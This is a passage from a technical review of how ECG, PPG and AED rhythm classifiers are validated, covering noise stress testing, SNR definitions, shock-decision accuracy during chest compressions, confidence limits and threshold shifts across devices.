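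Many recent studies take only the three noise recordings and add them to ECGs they choose themselves. *ARTA* (2026) adds electrode-motion noise from random starting points, at −2 to 12 dB, to test a method for measuring the intervals between beats. *TrustFlow-ECG* (2026) evaluates a network that removes noise, so it needs a clean original to compare with the restored signal. Its main test uses 4,000 ten-second windows from only eight ECG recordings. In AED research, *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026) adds such noise on top of chest-compression artefact.

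Half an hour of each noise type is not much if a network also trains on it. When the same stretches of noise appear in training and testing, the network can learn those particular artefacts. To prevent this, *DR-net-Mamba* (2026) uses the first 15 minutes for training and seven and a half minutes each for testing and evaluation. Each of the two shorter parts holds only 45 non-overlapping ten-second stretches.

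### Scaling the noise

Let S be the power of the clean signal, N the power of the noise recording, and a the factor by which the tester multiplies the noise. Multiplying a signal by a multiplies its power by a², so

SNR = 10 × log10(S / (N × a²)), which gives a = √(S / (N × 10^(SNR/10))).

For S = 0.04 and N = 0.01 mV², the factors are:

| SNR | Factor a |
|---|---|
| 24 dB | 0.13 |
| 12 dB | 0.50 |
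| 6 dB | 1.00 |
| 0 dB | 2.00 |
| −6 dB | 3.99 |

At 0 dB the noise has the same power as the signal. Each drop of 6 dB roughly doubles the height of the noise.

### Why equal SNRs can mean different noise

The formula does not specify how to measure S and N. For S, PhysioNet's program measures the height of the QRS complex from its lowest to its highest point, squares it and divides by 8. The mean squared voltage over the whole ECG recording is a less suitable measure because it rises with the heart rate, and faster beats are not necessarily easier to detect. For N, the program cuts the noise into one-second pieces and removes the mean of each piece, which reduces the weight of slow drift.

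The two definitions can differ by several decibels. For an ECG consisting only of one smooth R wave per second, 1 mV high and 80 milliseconds wide, PhysioNet's definition gives S = 0.125 mV², while the mean squared voltage (after subtracting the average) is about 0.037 mV². With the same value of N, a recording at 6 dB by mean power would be at about 11 dB on PhysioNet's scale. At 120 beats per minute, the gap shrinks from about 5 dB to 2.5 dB. The way N is calculated matters even more when the noise is slow drift. PhysioNet's calculation counts only about a tenth of the mean power of a wave with a five-second period, which adds another 10 dB to the gap.

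Other studies specify the noise in different ways. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* (2026) defines the noise level as the ratio of the artefact's amplitude to the ECG's, and treats 0.32 as 10 dB. That conversion works only if both amplitudes are measures of average power, such as the standard deviation. *TRACE* (2026) uses random noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.2 and a drift with a fixed amplitude of 1. If preprocessing has scaled every ECG to a standard deviation of 1, the signal-to-noise ratio by mean power is about 14 dB for the random noise and 3 dB for the drift, so the drift test is much harsher.

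When noise types are combined, the level stated for each one also no longer gives the total SNR. During training, *DR-net-Mamba* adds four types at once, at SNRs of 2.5, 7.5, 12.5 and 22.5 dB. If the noise types are independent, their powers add, and the total SNR is only about 1 dB.

A nominal SNR is also too high if the original ECG was not clean. *How the Level of Noise Affects Temporal Accuracy of a QRS Detector* adds muscle noise to all 48 recordings of a standard arrhythmia database and states that they already contain noise. If a recording starts at 15 dB and the tester adds independent noise at 15 dB, the noise power doubles and the true SNR is 12 dB.

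Even the first edition of the noise database listed incorrect SNRs. PhysioNet recalculated them and found that one recording had 4.2 dB in one channel and −1.2 dB in the other. A validation report should therefore give the formulas for signal (S) and noise (N), the noise level in millivolts and a few example traces, so that readers can judge whether two studies used comparable noise.

### What recent networks lost

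Li and colleagues tested DeepArrhythmia, which is built around a language model and labels each beat using the ECG, a picture of the trace and a set of measurements. They added noise to 400 ten-second segments containing 5,374 beats, chosen to include many abnormal beats, and defined SNR by mean power. In the table, micro-F1 pools all beats, while macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes, so a rare class counts as much as the normal class.

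| SNR | Random noise: micro-F1 | Random noise: macro-F1 | Baseline wander: micro-F1 | Baseline wander: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.848 | 0.561 |
| 24 dB | 0.846 | 0.553 | 0.848 | 0.563 |
| 18 dB | 0.849 | 0.564 | 0.847 | 0.557 |
| 12 dB | 0.841 | 0.541 | 0.844 | 0.548 |
| 6 dB | 0.820 | 0.487 | 0.843 | 0.541 |

Random noise at 6 dB hardly affected normal beats, but the F1 score for ventricular beats fell from 0.848 to 0.755.

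The test does not fully support the paper's conclusion that the system is robust to realistic noise. The test left out muscle noise and electrode motion. The baseline-wander result mainly measures how well a filter removes drift before the system classifies the beats. The researchers also supplied the beat positions and intervals from the clean signal, so noise could not cause a missed or extra beat.

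A separate test of beat-detection errors inserted false beats into otherwise unchanged recordings. The system labelled 63% of the false beats as arrhythmias, and the F1 score for real early beats that started above the ventricles fell by 0.30. Electrode motion produces false beats of this kind, so it would probably reduce performance more than random noise at the same SNR.

Boulanger (2026), in *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight*, tested a network that combines the ECG with an accelerometer signal to separate normal from abnormal rhythms. Its training included noise at three levels. Accuracy fell from 99.5% on clean signals to 88.2% at −6 dB, the lowest SNR tested. Li and colleagues count about 83% of the beats in the underlying database as normal. If the test set had a similar mix, a program that labelled everything normal would be only about five percentage points less accurate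 than the network at −6 dB. The database has no accelerometer recordings, so the movement signals in this test cannot come from the movements that produced the noise. Boulanger also used recordings of healthy people walking, running and gesturing, which contain both signals and allow a direct count of false alarms.

Ashhad, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG*, added random noise and all three types of recorded noise at signal-to-noise ratios from 15 down to 0 dB. Their network lost less performance than versions that combined its two inputs in other ways. But they report the noise results only in graphs, and they describe an 80–20 split without saying whether they kept each patient's recordings on one side of it. If some patients were on both sides, the results may be too high at every noise level.

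A small loss under noise can also mean that the classifier already performed poorly on clean recordings. The network proposed in *A Deep Learning Framework Based on Denoising and 2D Image Encoding* (2026) recognized none of the early beats from above the ventricles even in clean recordings, so noise could not lower that result. It classified about 68% of abnormal beats as normal at 6 dB and 74% at −12 dB. The curve for each class therefore has to include the result on clean recordings.

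The ranking of networks can depend on the type of noise. *TRACE* compares models trained in the same way on PTB-XL, a large public ECG collection. It reports the highest F1 score for its own network with random noise, but with drift that network scored 52, while two competing models stayed above 56. All models kept the operating thresholds chosen on clean data, as they would in use. Retuning them for each noise level would have made the losses look smaller.

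### The same test for a pulse signal

For watches, the duration and type of an artefact can be more informative than a single SNR. *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20,000 clean 25-second PPG signals, half of them with atrial fibrillation, and added four types of artefact modelled on real wrist recordings. Each artefact lasted 4, 8 or 12 seconds, which brought the total to 260,000 signals.

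They compared a neural network that receives the PPG itself with a detector that receives measurements of rhythm irregularity and signal quality. Subtracting the reported losses from the clean results gives these values for 12-second artefacts:

| Artefact | Network: sensitivity | Network: specificity | Measurements: sensitivity | Measurements: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
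| Device displacement | 40% | 83% | 63% | 87% |
| Forearm motion | 67% | 83% | 75% | 83% |
| Hand motion | 76% | 84% | 80% | 79% |
| Poor contact | 85% | 84% | 81% | 73% |

The network missed more fibrillation when the watch shifted on the wrist, and the measurement-based detector gave more false alarms when contact was poor. The network's performance dropped as soon as an artefact appeared and then changed little as the artefact lengthened, while the measurement-based detector got steadily worse. Testing only one artefact duration would not have shown this difference.

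The simulated patients without atrial fibrillation had beat intervals from a database of normal rhythm, so frequent early beats were probably rare in the test. These beats are a major cause of false alarms on watches, and specificity could therefore be lower in ordinary use.

### What added noise cannot show

PhysioNet's *Noise stress testing* acknowledges that not all noise adds to the signal, but argues that most troublesome noise does. This is reasonable for ECGs from skin electrodes, though several faults in implants and wearables work differently. A fuller description of the recorded signal y is

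y = g × x + n, cut off at the limits of the amplifier,

where x is the heart signal, n is the noise and g is the quality of the contact, from 0 to 1. The stress test changes only n.

The test therefore leaves out saturation. PhysioNet stored the ready-made ECGs at 0 and −6 dB in a wider number format because some values exceeded the 12-bit range used for the others. A 12-bit recorder would have clipped those values, so the classifier receives peaks it would never get from such a device. The tester can clip the mixed signal at the device's limits, but this does not reproduce the time a saturated amplifier may need to recover.

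When an electrode loses contact, g falls towards zero and the heartbeats disappear. Adding noise alone leaves the heartbeats in the signal, so a network may still find them. Sološenko and colleagues' simulation of poor contact has the same problem, because they added the artefact to an intact pulse. This may partly explain why the network's sensitivity fell by only seven percentage points. To imitate lost contact, the tester has to shrink the heart signal as well as add noise.

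Half an hour of noise recordings may contain nothing that resembles ventricular fibrillation. If one stretch does resemble it, averaging the results over many random excerpts hides that stretch's effect. The team can search its noise recordings for the stretches that produce the highest fibrillation scores and report the results for those stretches separately.

PhysioNet's S is also hard to use when testing whether noise hides fibrillation, because it depends on normal QRS complexes, which fibrillation does not have. The tester can set the noise in millivolts during the patient's normal rhythm and then add the same noise to the fibrillation. If the fibrillation waves are a quarter of the height of the normal beats, the height-based SNR will be about 12 dB lower than during normal rhythm.

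PhysioNet notes that physical activity, noise and temporary shortage of blood to the heart muscle tend to occur together. Adding muscle noise to an ECG recorded at rest reproduces the noise but not the faster heart rate of exercise or the changes in the shape of the beats. To test the combination, the team needs recordings of people exercising, with a second device as the reference.

For an implant, the team also needs noise from the implant itself, because recordings from skin electrodes don't contain the spikes of a fractured lead or the effects of the implant's filters. One way to extract this noise is to align a patient's beats, calculate their median shape and subtract it from a noisy recording. Differences between beats remain in the result, so this method works best when the rhythm is regular.

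An attacker who knows the network can calculate a tiny change to an ECG that reverses the network's classification. Testing with such changes gives a worst case but does not estimate how often natural noise will cause an error.

### Electromagnetic immunity tests

Immunity tests expose a complete device to electromagnetic interference in a laboratory. ISO 14117 describes these tests, at frequencies up to 3 gigahertz, for pacemakers, ICDs and cardiac resynchronization devices, which coordinate the two ventricles by pacing. At lower frequencies, the laboratory feeds interference voltages into the lead connections through a circuit that simulates body tissue. At the highest frequencies, it places an antenna near the device. The laboratory then checks whether the device keeps working as programmed.

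IEC 60601-1-2 covers medical electrical equipment outside the body, such as AEDs. Its tests include static discharges, radio fields and disturbances on the mains supply. The manufacturer uses its risk analysis to decide which functions must keep working and how much disturbance to them is acceptable.

A pass shows that interference of a specified type and strength did not disrupt those functions. If the classifier runs inside the device and its outputs are among the pass criteria, the test covers the classifier too. But the laboratory typically uses a simulated heart signal with few variations, so a pass does not give an error rate for patients. A network that correctly classifies a regular simulated beat may still misclassify a real one with a tall T wave under the same interference. Neither standard covers muscle noise, fractured leads or a watch shifting on the wrist.

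Immunity tests of an implant don't cover a classifier that runs on a server. If the maker retrains a classifier without changing the device, the earlier results still show how much interference reaches the signal, but not how the new network will respond to it. The maker can save the signals the device records during the immunity tests, add the same interference to patients' recordings, and run those recordings through each new version of the network.

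## Testing shock decisions during chest compressions

An AED often has to decide whether to shock a patient who is receiving chest compressions. The compressions produce an artefact that can be at least as large as the heart signal, so most AEDs instruct the rescuer to stop before the device analyses the rhythm. Researchers have tried for more than two decades to make this pause unnecessary, in recent years mostly with neural networks.

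### What the pause costs

Chest compressions push some blood through the brain and heart muscle. The pressure driving this flow builds up over several compressions and drops within seconds when they stop. According to *Comparison of Neural Network Structures for Identifying Shockable Rhythm During Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, rescuers interrupt compressions every two minutes for rhythm analysis. If each interruption lasts 15 seconds, the patient goes without compressions for an eighth of the time.

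*Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel*, by Lim, Hicks and colleagues, cites evidence that longer pauses before a shock are associated with lower survival to hospital discharge. Difficult resuscitations may have longer pauses, which could explain part of this association. *Fully Convolutional Deep Neural Networks with Optimized Hyperparameters* argues for shortening the pause because even a delay of 5 to 10 seconds between the last compression and the shock matters.

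### What compressions do to the ECG

Each chest compression shifts the pads, stretches the skin under them and moves the heart, which adds a wave to the ECG. At 100 to 120 compressions a minute, this artefact has its energy near 1.7 to 2 Hz (cycles per second) and at multiples of that frequency, around 3.3 to 4 Hz and 5 to 6 Hz. Ventricular fibrillation is typically strongest between about 3 and 7 Hz, so a filter that removes the multiples also removes part of the fibrillation signal.

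If the heart is in asystole, regular compressions can look like a heart rhythm of 110 beats per minute. If it is beating slowly, the beats and compression waves combine into an irregular trace that can resemble fibrillation. Rescuers speed up, tire and change places, so a filter tuned to a fixed rate doesn't remove all of the artefact.

Researchers express the size of the artefact in decibels, much as the noise stress test does, but their definitions differ. Lim and colleagues divide the power of the clean ECG by the power of the artefact alone. According to them, Jekova and Krasteva (2021), in *Optimization of End-to-End Convolutional Neural Networks*, divide it by the power of the ECG and artefact combined. When the ECG and artefact are independent and equally strong, the first definition gives 0 dB and the second gives −3 dB.

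### The 1997 performance goals

In 1997 the American Heart Association (AHA) published accuracy goals for AEDs, with a separate goal for each type of rhythm. The lower confidence limits in this table come from an AED manual by Philips.

| Rhythm | Minimum number of recordings | Goal | Lower confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation | 200 | Sensitivity above 90% | 87% |
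| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | 50 | Sensitivity above 75% | 67% |
| Normal sinus rhythm | 100 | Specificity above 99% | 97% |
| Asystole | 100 | Specificity above 95% | 92% |
| Other non-shockable rhythms | 30 | Specificity above 95% | 88% |

Fibrillation counts as coarse if its waves measure at least 0.2 mV from peak to trough. For finer fibrillation and slower ventricular tachycardia, makers only have to report their results.

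The goals allow one missed fibrillation in ten but only one false shock decision in a hundred sinus rhythms. This is probably because an AED that misses fibrillation can still detect it at the next analysis, while a shock could cause a dangerous arrhythmia in someone who had only fainted.

The confidence limits are one-sided, at the 90% level. They are close to what a maker would get by scoring exactly the goal on the minimum number of recordings. For fibrillation,

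0.90 − 1.28 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) ≈ 0.873.

A maker can therefore meet both the 200-recording minimum and the 90% sensitivity goal by scoring just above 90%, although the true sensitivity could easily be 88%. Some makers test far more recordings than the minimum. ZOLL's *ECG Analysis Algorithm Accuracy* lists 536 recordings for the 90% goal and 2,210 for the 99% goal.

The matching international standard for defibrillators, IEC 60601-2-4, is less detailed. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS 13450-2-4* (2009) reproduces the 2005 text, which requires a sensitivity above 90% for fibrillation of at least 0.2 mV, a sensitivity above 75% for ventricular tachycardia if the device is meant to detect it, and a specificity above 95% for all non-shockable rhythms together. It recommends but does not require reporting specificity for each non-shockable group, and it has no separate 99% requirement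 for sinus rhythm. A detector that wrongly advised a shock in 3% of sinus rhythms could meet this standard and still fall well short of the AHA goal.

The 2005 text also requires makers to collect the test rhythms with electrodes and signal processing similar to the device's own. The IEC published a third edition in 2010 and an amended version in 2018. Lim and colleagues describe the 2010 edition as adopting the AHA's targets, but a maker should check its wording on sinus rhythm, given the 2005 wording.

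Lim and colleagues still apply the AHA's figures in 2026, and HMP Global Learning Network's *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs* notes that national and international standards also use them. Both the AHA goals and the IEC requirements apply to ECGs without artefacts. No separate standard exists for analysis during compressions, so researchers use the same figures there, even though the task is harder.

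### Giving the network the raw signal

Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network can classify the ECG without first removing the compression artefact. They trained it on 8,559 segments from public PhysioNet recordings. For testing, they added compression artefacts to clean 14-second ECGs from 464 people, supplied by the AED maker Defibtech. The artefacts came from 40 patients in asystole, whose hearts contributed almost nothing to the signal, and the researchers used different artefacts for training and testing.

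The system contains three small networks. One makes a provisional decision from eight seconds of signal, and one of the other two, trained with more examples of the proposed class, checks it. If the two networks disagree, the system gives no decision. The researchers count these cases as non-shockable, so a fibrillation case with no decision counts as missed. They trained 15 versions of the system on different parts of the data and averaged the results.

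| Rhythm (number of people) | Artefact at 0 dB | Artefact at −3 dB | AHA goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (41) | 95.8–98.3% | At least 92.1% | Above 90% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (31) | 90.3–93.1% | At least 89.8% | Above 75% |
| Sinus rhythm (169) | 99.2–99.4% | 98.4–98.7% | Above 99% |
| Other non-shockable (214) | 95.5–96.2% | 93.9–94.5% | Above 95% |
| Asystole (9) | 86.7–91.5% | 85.0–90.0% | Above 95% |

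The ranges cover six conditions, five of which add other noise to the compressions. The system met the goals for sinus rhythm and the other non-shockable rhythms in all six conditions at 0 dB, but it met them in none at −3 dB, where the artefact is 1.4 times as high. The paper does not report how often real compressions exceed 0 dB, so its results cannot show how often an AED would meet the goals in use.

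Another problem with the asystole result is that the researchers scaled each artefact to the power of the ECG they added it to. Asystole had a median standard deviation of 0.0055 mV, against 0.2446 mV for sinus rhythm, so at 0 dB the artefact added to asystole was about 45 times smaller than the one added to sinus rhythm. In a real arrest, a stopped heart does not make the compression artefact smaller. The networks also received the size of the signal as an input, which raised specificity for asystole from 63.5% to 89.3%. Part of that gain probably depends on the scaling, because real compressions would make the signal large. The researchers could check this by testing the networks on the unused artefact recordings at their original voltage, since these were recorded during compressions in real asystole.

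Specificity for asystole was also higher with all three types of added noise (91.5%) than with none (86.7%). This difference may be due to chance, since there were only nine people. But the researchers had also made extra training examples of asystole from recorded noise, so the networks may have learned to associate that noise with asystole.

A single, wider network with the same number of weights met both goals in none of the six conditions at 0 dB. Another design, whose layers combine samples from further apart, met both in five. The study found no statistically significant difference between this design and the three-network system, so the evidence that three networks are better than one well-designed network is weak.

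The system takes 6.7 milliseconds per decision on a server processor, but nobody has yet run it on an AED. The researchers also stored most of the weights as eight-bit numbers to save memory, using sample recordings to set the numerical ranges. When only 4 of 4,396 of these recordings were asystole, specificity for asystole fell by 6.5 percentage points, while the other results hardly changed. Makers should therefore test the compressed version they will install.

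Krasteva, Didon and colleagues (*Deep Learning Strategy for Sliding ECG Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, 2023) used 13,570 ECG episodes recorded during real resuscitations after cardiac arrests outside hospital. They gave networks 5, 10 or 15 seconds of raw ECG and repeated the analysis 26 times, moving the window forward by one second each time. Compressions could start or stop anywhere in a window, whereas Lim and colleagues excluded artefact recordings with pauses longer than a second. Lim and colleagues summarize the 10-second results as 92 to 94.4% sensitivity for fibrillation and 98.2 to 99.5% specificity for sinus rhythm. They add that the method needs two to three seconds of fairly clean ECG within the window, so it shortens the pause in compressions but doesn't remove it.

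Jekova and Krasteva also used raw ECGs from real cardiac arrests, and compared 1,500 network designs with two to seven convolutional layers. Choosing among so many designs makes it especially important to test the chosen one on data not used for training or selection.

### Removing the artefact first

A filter can estimate the compression artefact and subtract it before a classifier decides whether to advise a shock. Many filters need a second measurement, such as compression depth or the electrical resistance between the pads, and many existing AEDs lack the sensors to take it.

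In another 2026 study, Lim and colleagues used a network to reconstruct a clean ECG, which a classifier then labelled. On the same 464 people, this method reached 97.5% sensitivity for fibrillation and 97.2% specificity for the other non-shockable rhythms. These figures exclude the 3.6% of cases without a decision, whereas the raw-signal study counted such cases as non-shockable. Excluding them typically raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so the two systems' figures are not directly comparable.

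The researchers also found that the reconstruction and the classifier could not be validated separately. The reconstruction worked adequately with the commercial classifier they had developed it for. When they replaced that classifier with a network trained on more varied data, specificity for asystole and atrial flutter fell. The reconstruction had added regular-looking waves to asystole and enlarged the waves of atrial flutter. A manufacturer that updates either part therefore has to test both together again.

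*Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Using Convolutional Neural Networks* applied an adaptive filter and then a convolutional neural network to 3,319 nine-second segments recorded during compressions, 586 of them shockable. Median sensitivity was 95.8% and specificity 96.1%. A random forest using hand-designed measurements of the same kind of signal was only 0.6 percentage points less accurate, so deep learning added little after filtering.

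Earlier studies passed the filtered ECG to conventional rules, which use hand-designed measurements of rate, shape and baseline. Lim and colleagues' comparison includes two such studies on real arrests, from 2009 and 2010. In both, the rules detected fibrillation well, but residual artefact caused many false shock decisions.

| Method | Test signals | Sensitivity for fibrillation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
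| Raw signal, three networks (2026) | Artefact added to clean ECGs | 98.2% | 99.4% sinus, 95.9% other |
| Reconstruction, then classifier (2026) | Artefact added to the same ECGs | 97.5% | 99.3% sinus, 97.2% other |
| Raw signal, 10-second window (2023) | Real arrests | 92–94.4% | 98.2–99.5% sinus, 96–97% other |
| Filter, then network | Recorded during compressions | 95.8% (all shockable) | 96.1% (all non-shockable) |
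| Filter, then rules (2010) | Real arrests | 93.3% | 89.1% |
| Filter, then rules (2009) | Real arrests | 95.6% | 86.4% |

The learned methods clearly improve specificity over the older rules. Readers can't use the table to rank the learned methods against each other, because the two highest sensitivities for fibrillation come from tests in which researchers added the artefact themselves.

*A review of progress and an advanced method for shock advice algorithms* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Le, 2022) reports that traditional threshold methods have not met the AHA goals even in general. That may be true of the simple rules in the research literature, but ZOLL and Philips state in their manuals that their AEDs meet the goals on clean signals.

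### From public recordings to real arrests

Networks tested on public hospital recordings often score above 99%. *LDIAED* (Nasimi and Yazdchi, 2022) reports 99.1% accuracy on 1.4-second segments from three public databases. On real cardiac arrests, the results in the table above are mostly between 92 and 97%. This gap is a poor estimate of how much any one network's performance would drop, because the figures come from different networks and the gap reflects several changes, including compressions, different electrodes and sicker patients.

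The public databases are also small. Monachino, Zanchi and colleagues used the same three in *Overcoming data scarcity in life-threatening arrhythmia detection*, which gave them recordings from 102 people, 20 of them in the test set. The largest group came from a hospital laboratory that recorded its patients between 1975 and 1979. The researchers removed segments labelled as noise because they could not assign a clear rhythm to them. This is reasonable for training, but a test set without those segments cannot show how an AED performs on the signals where it is most likely to fail. The databases' recordings also do not easily meet the IEC requirement for electrodes and signal processing similar to the device's own.

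Labels are also a problem. Lim and colleagues found that the annotation for normal rhythm in one PhysioNet database also marked dying heart rhythms and lost signal in others. They kept only 45 of 92 candidate asystole segments because many of the rest looked more like a very slow heartbeat.

Their study also measures most directly how well a network carries over from public recordings to an AED maker's data. They retrained the system without the extra training examples they had designed for asystole and fast non-shockable rhythms. It then failed to meet the goals in all six conditions at 0 dB. Specificity was 12 to 16 percentage points lower for asystole and 1.2 to 1.4 points lower for the other non-shockable rhythms, while sensitivity for fibrillation hardly changed. What the network learned about fibrillation from the public recordings therefore carried over, and most of the loss was in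 rhythms that these recordings represent badly.

The repaired system's results are probably somewhat optimistic because the test patients' characteristics influenced its design, although none of those patients appeared in training. The researchers chose the voltage range of the artificial asystole to cover the range in the test group, and used that group's heart rates to judge how fast the added rhythms should be. They also set the operating threshold using only rhythm types that occur in the test group. Testing on a new group of patients would give a fairer result, ideally with ECGs recorded during actual compressions.

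### Counting the confidence interval

Krasteva, Jekova and colleagues used recordings from real cardiac arrests to validate a shock advisory system for AEDs made by Schiller. After three successive analyses during compressions, 14 seconds from the start, the system recognized 135 of 151 fibrillations and correctly classified 73 of 74 normal sinus rhythms as not needing a shock. For each of these proportions, the 90% one-sided lower confidence limit is the true rate at which a result at least this good would occur only 10% of the time.

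| Rhythm | Observed | Lower limit | AHA's lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | 89.4% | 85% | 87% |
| Normal sinus rhythm | 98.6% | 95% | 97% |

Both results miss the goal and the limit, and both samples are smaller than the AHA's minimum. Correctly detecting one more fibrillation recording would have raised the observed sensitivity to 90.1%, just above the goal, but the limit would still have been about 86%. These calculations assume that each recording came from a different patient.

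With 100 sinus rhythm recordings, a classifier must make no errors to exceed the 99% specificity goal, because one error gives exactly 99%. Even with no errors, the lower confidence limit is 0.1^(1/100), or 97.7%. To show with the same confidence that the true specificity is above 99%, a maker would need 230 recordings with no errors, or about 800 with four errors.

Lim and colleagues state that the two goals they assessed are met even at the lower end of their 95% intervals. For sinus rhythm, they give that lower end as 99.09%, but elsewhere they describe the interval as about two percentage points wide. These statements can't both be right, because specificity can't exceed 100%, so an interval that wide would have to extend to about 98% or lower.

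An average over 15 trained versions also hides differences between them, and an AED contains only one. With no added noise at 0 dB, specificity for sinus rhythm averaged 99.36%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. If the values are roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of the versions were below 99%. By the same reasoning, about a third missed the goal for the other non-shockable rhythms. A maker has to choose one version before the final test and report that version's result.

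Some of the small groups support stronger conclusions than others. If one version recognized 40 of the 41 fibrillations, its lower confidence limit would be about 91%, above the AHA's 87%. For asystole, even nine correct answers out of nine would give a lower limit of only 77%.

### AEDs that already analyse during compressions

At least two commercial algorithms analyse the rhythm during compressions: cprINSIGHT in Stryker's LIFEPAK CR2 and Schiller's AWC (Analyze Whilst Compressing). Lim and colleagues list both as proprietary, and one cannot tell from the published accuracy figures whether either contains a learned model.

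The cprINSIGHT algorithm also uses the electrical resistance between the pads. In clinical use it had a sensitivity of 96% for fibrillation and a specificity of 98% for sinus rhythm, but these figures exclude the roughly 30% of analyses in which it reached no decision. If fibrillation was as likely as other rhythms to go undecided, the algorithm recognized about 67% of all fibrillations while compressions continued. When it reaches no decision, the AED can still pause for a conventional analysis and treat any fibrillation found then.

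AWC classifies the rhythm from the ECG and uses resistance only to confirm that compressions are taking place. If it detects a shockable rhythm, the AED pauses compressions and checks the decision on a cleaner signal, which happened in 27.7% of analyses. Sensitivity for fibrillation was 94.9%, and specificity was 100% for sinus rhythm but 86.5% for asystole. With the second check, a false detection during compressions can lead to a short pause instead of an unnecessary shock.

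## Testing on other devices, electrodes and patients

A change of device can harm a classifier in two ways. The scores of true events and non-events may overlap more, so that no operating threshold separates them well. Or all the scores may shift together, so that the old threshold is too high or too low. External validation, which uses data from a hospital, device or population not used to build the model, can reveal both problems. But researchers who report only the area under the curve (AUC) will miss the second.

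### Good ranking, wrong threshold

The AUC measures only how well the scores rank true events above non-events. If a new device adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and the AUC stay the same.

Suppose a network's raw scores follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for other rhythms and 3 for atrial fibrillation. A threshold of 1.28 gives a specificity of 90%. A team then moves the network to two other devices. One adds high-frequency noise that resembles the fine atrial waves of fibrillation, which raises every score by 2. The other smooths the signal, which lowers every score by 2.

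| Device | AUC | Sensitivity at 1.28 | Specificity at 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.3% | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| All scores 2 higher | 98.3% | 99.99% | 23.6% |
| All scores 2 lower | 98.3% | 39.0% | 99.95% |

The first new device would overwhelm a clinic with false alarms, and the second would miss most of the fibrillation. Moving the threshold by 2 would fix either problem, but the team needs recordings from the new device to find this out.

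Pooling recordings from the two devices doesn't solve the problem. If half the test recordings of each class came from the original device and half from the one with higher scores, the AUC would be about 93%, which matches neither device's own AUC. The team should calculate the AUC for each device separately, and report sensitivity and specificity at the threshold it will use. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a 2026 primer on wearable ECGs, also recommends reporting positive predictive value and false-alarm rates alongside the AUC.

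### One lead instead of twelve

A hospital ECG normally has 12 leads. Here "lead" means one view of the heart's electrical activity, measured between particular electrodes on the limbs and chest, not a wire. Lead I measures the voltage between the two arms, which is roughly what a handheld recorder or a watch measures when the user touches it with both hands. Most of the large, well-labelled public collections contain 12-lead ECGs, so developers would like to train on them and use the trained classifiers on single-lead devices.

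Early evidence suggested that classifiers lose little performance when they have fewer leads. PhysioNet and the Computing in Cardiology conference run a yearly challenge in which teams compete on hidden test data. The 2021 challenge, "Will two do?", tested how much performance drops with fewer leads. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores changed by less than 2% between the 12-lead and two-lead test sets. A 2024 study, *Convolutional neural network (CNN)-enabled electrocardiogram (ECG) analysis*, found only a limited drop in AUC with lead I alone.

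Neither result shows that a model trained on hospital ECGs will work on a watch. The researchers took 12-lead hospital recordings and deleted leads, so the electrodes, amplifier and noise stayed the same. The challenge teams also knew which leads they would get and trained their models for those leads. The challenge scored only 30 conditions, all of which a cardiologist can diagnose from the ECG itself. Coppola and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which networks trained on lead I from hospital ECGs lost accuracy on smartwatch and handheld recordings.

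### Eight models on a handheld recorder and a patch

Coppola and colleagues studied what happens when a model is not retrained for a new device. They compared their own foundation model, RELAY, with seven published ones. Foundation models are networks trained once on a very large collection of data and then adapted to many tasks. They adapted all eight models to PTB-XL, whose 71 labels include atrial fibrillation and sinus rhythm, using only 12-lead ECGs.

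The researchers then tested the models on recordings from two real devices. The first set, from the 2017 PhysioNet challenge, contains 758 recordings of atrial fibrillation and 5,076 of normal rhythm, made with a handheld AliveCor recorder. For the second, they drew 58,657 ten-second windows from Icentia11k, a dataset recorded from 11,000 people wearing an adhesive patch.

For each model, they chose the threshold that gave 90% specificity for atrial fibrillation on a validation set of 2,183 twelve-lead ECGs, and applied it unchanged to the device recordings. For the AliveCor recordings, they also tried a threshold chosen on lead I alone, as a developer could do if they knew which device would be used. Each cell shows sensitivity and then specificity for atrial fibrillation, in per cent.

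| Model | Hospital ECG, 12-lead threshold | AliveCor, 12-lead threshold | AliveCor, lead-I threshold | Patch, 12-lead threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder | 98.0 / 90.0 | 100.0 / 0.9 | 65.3 / 75.7 | 100.0 / 0.2 |
| ECG-JEPA | 98.0 / 90.2 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 78.9 / 81.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| ST-MEM | 96.7 / 90.8 | ≤ 11.0 / ≥ 86 | 0.4 / 99.5 | 39.0 / 91.7 |
| MERL | 94.1 / 90.0 | 97.2 / 3.4 | 33.9 / 82.1 | 95.6 / 6.2 |
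| ECGFM-KED | 94.7 / 89.7 | ≤ 11.0 / ≥ 86 | 5.0 / 93.8 | 77.0 / 20.7 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 96.1 / 89.4 | 3.6 / 95.6 | 5.7 / 93.2 | 31.7 / 70.3 |
| ECG-CPC | 97.4 / 89.1 | 98.4 / 1.7 | 8.8 / 98.0 | 99.8 / 0.2 |
| RELAY | 95.4 / 90.9 | 98.7 / 41.4 | 97.6 / 49.8 | 94.1 / 72.9 |

(The limits for ST-MEM and ECGFM-KED follow from ranges given in the paper's text. The patch figures are averages over the possible ways of feeding its signal to the model.)

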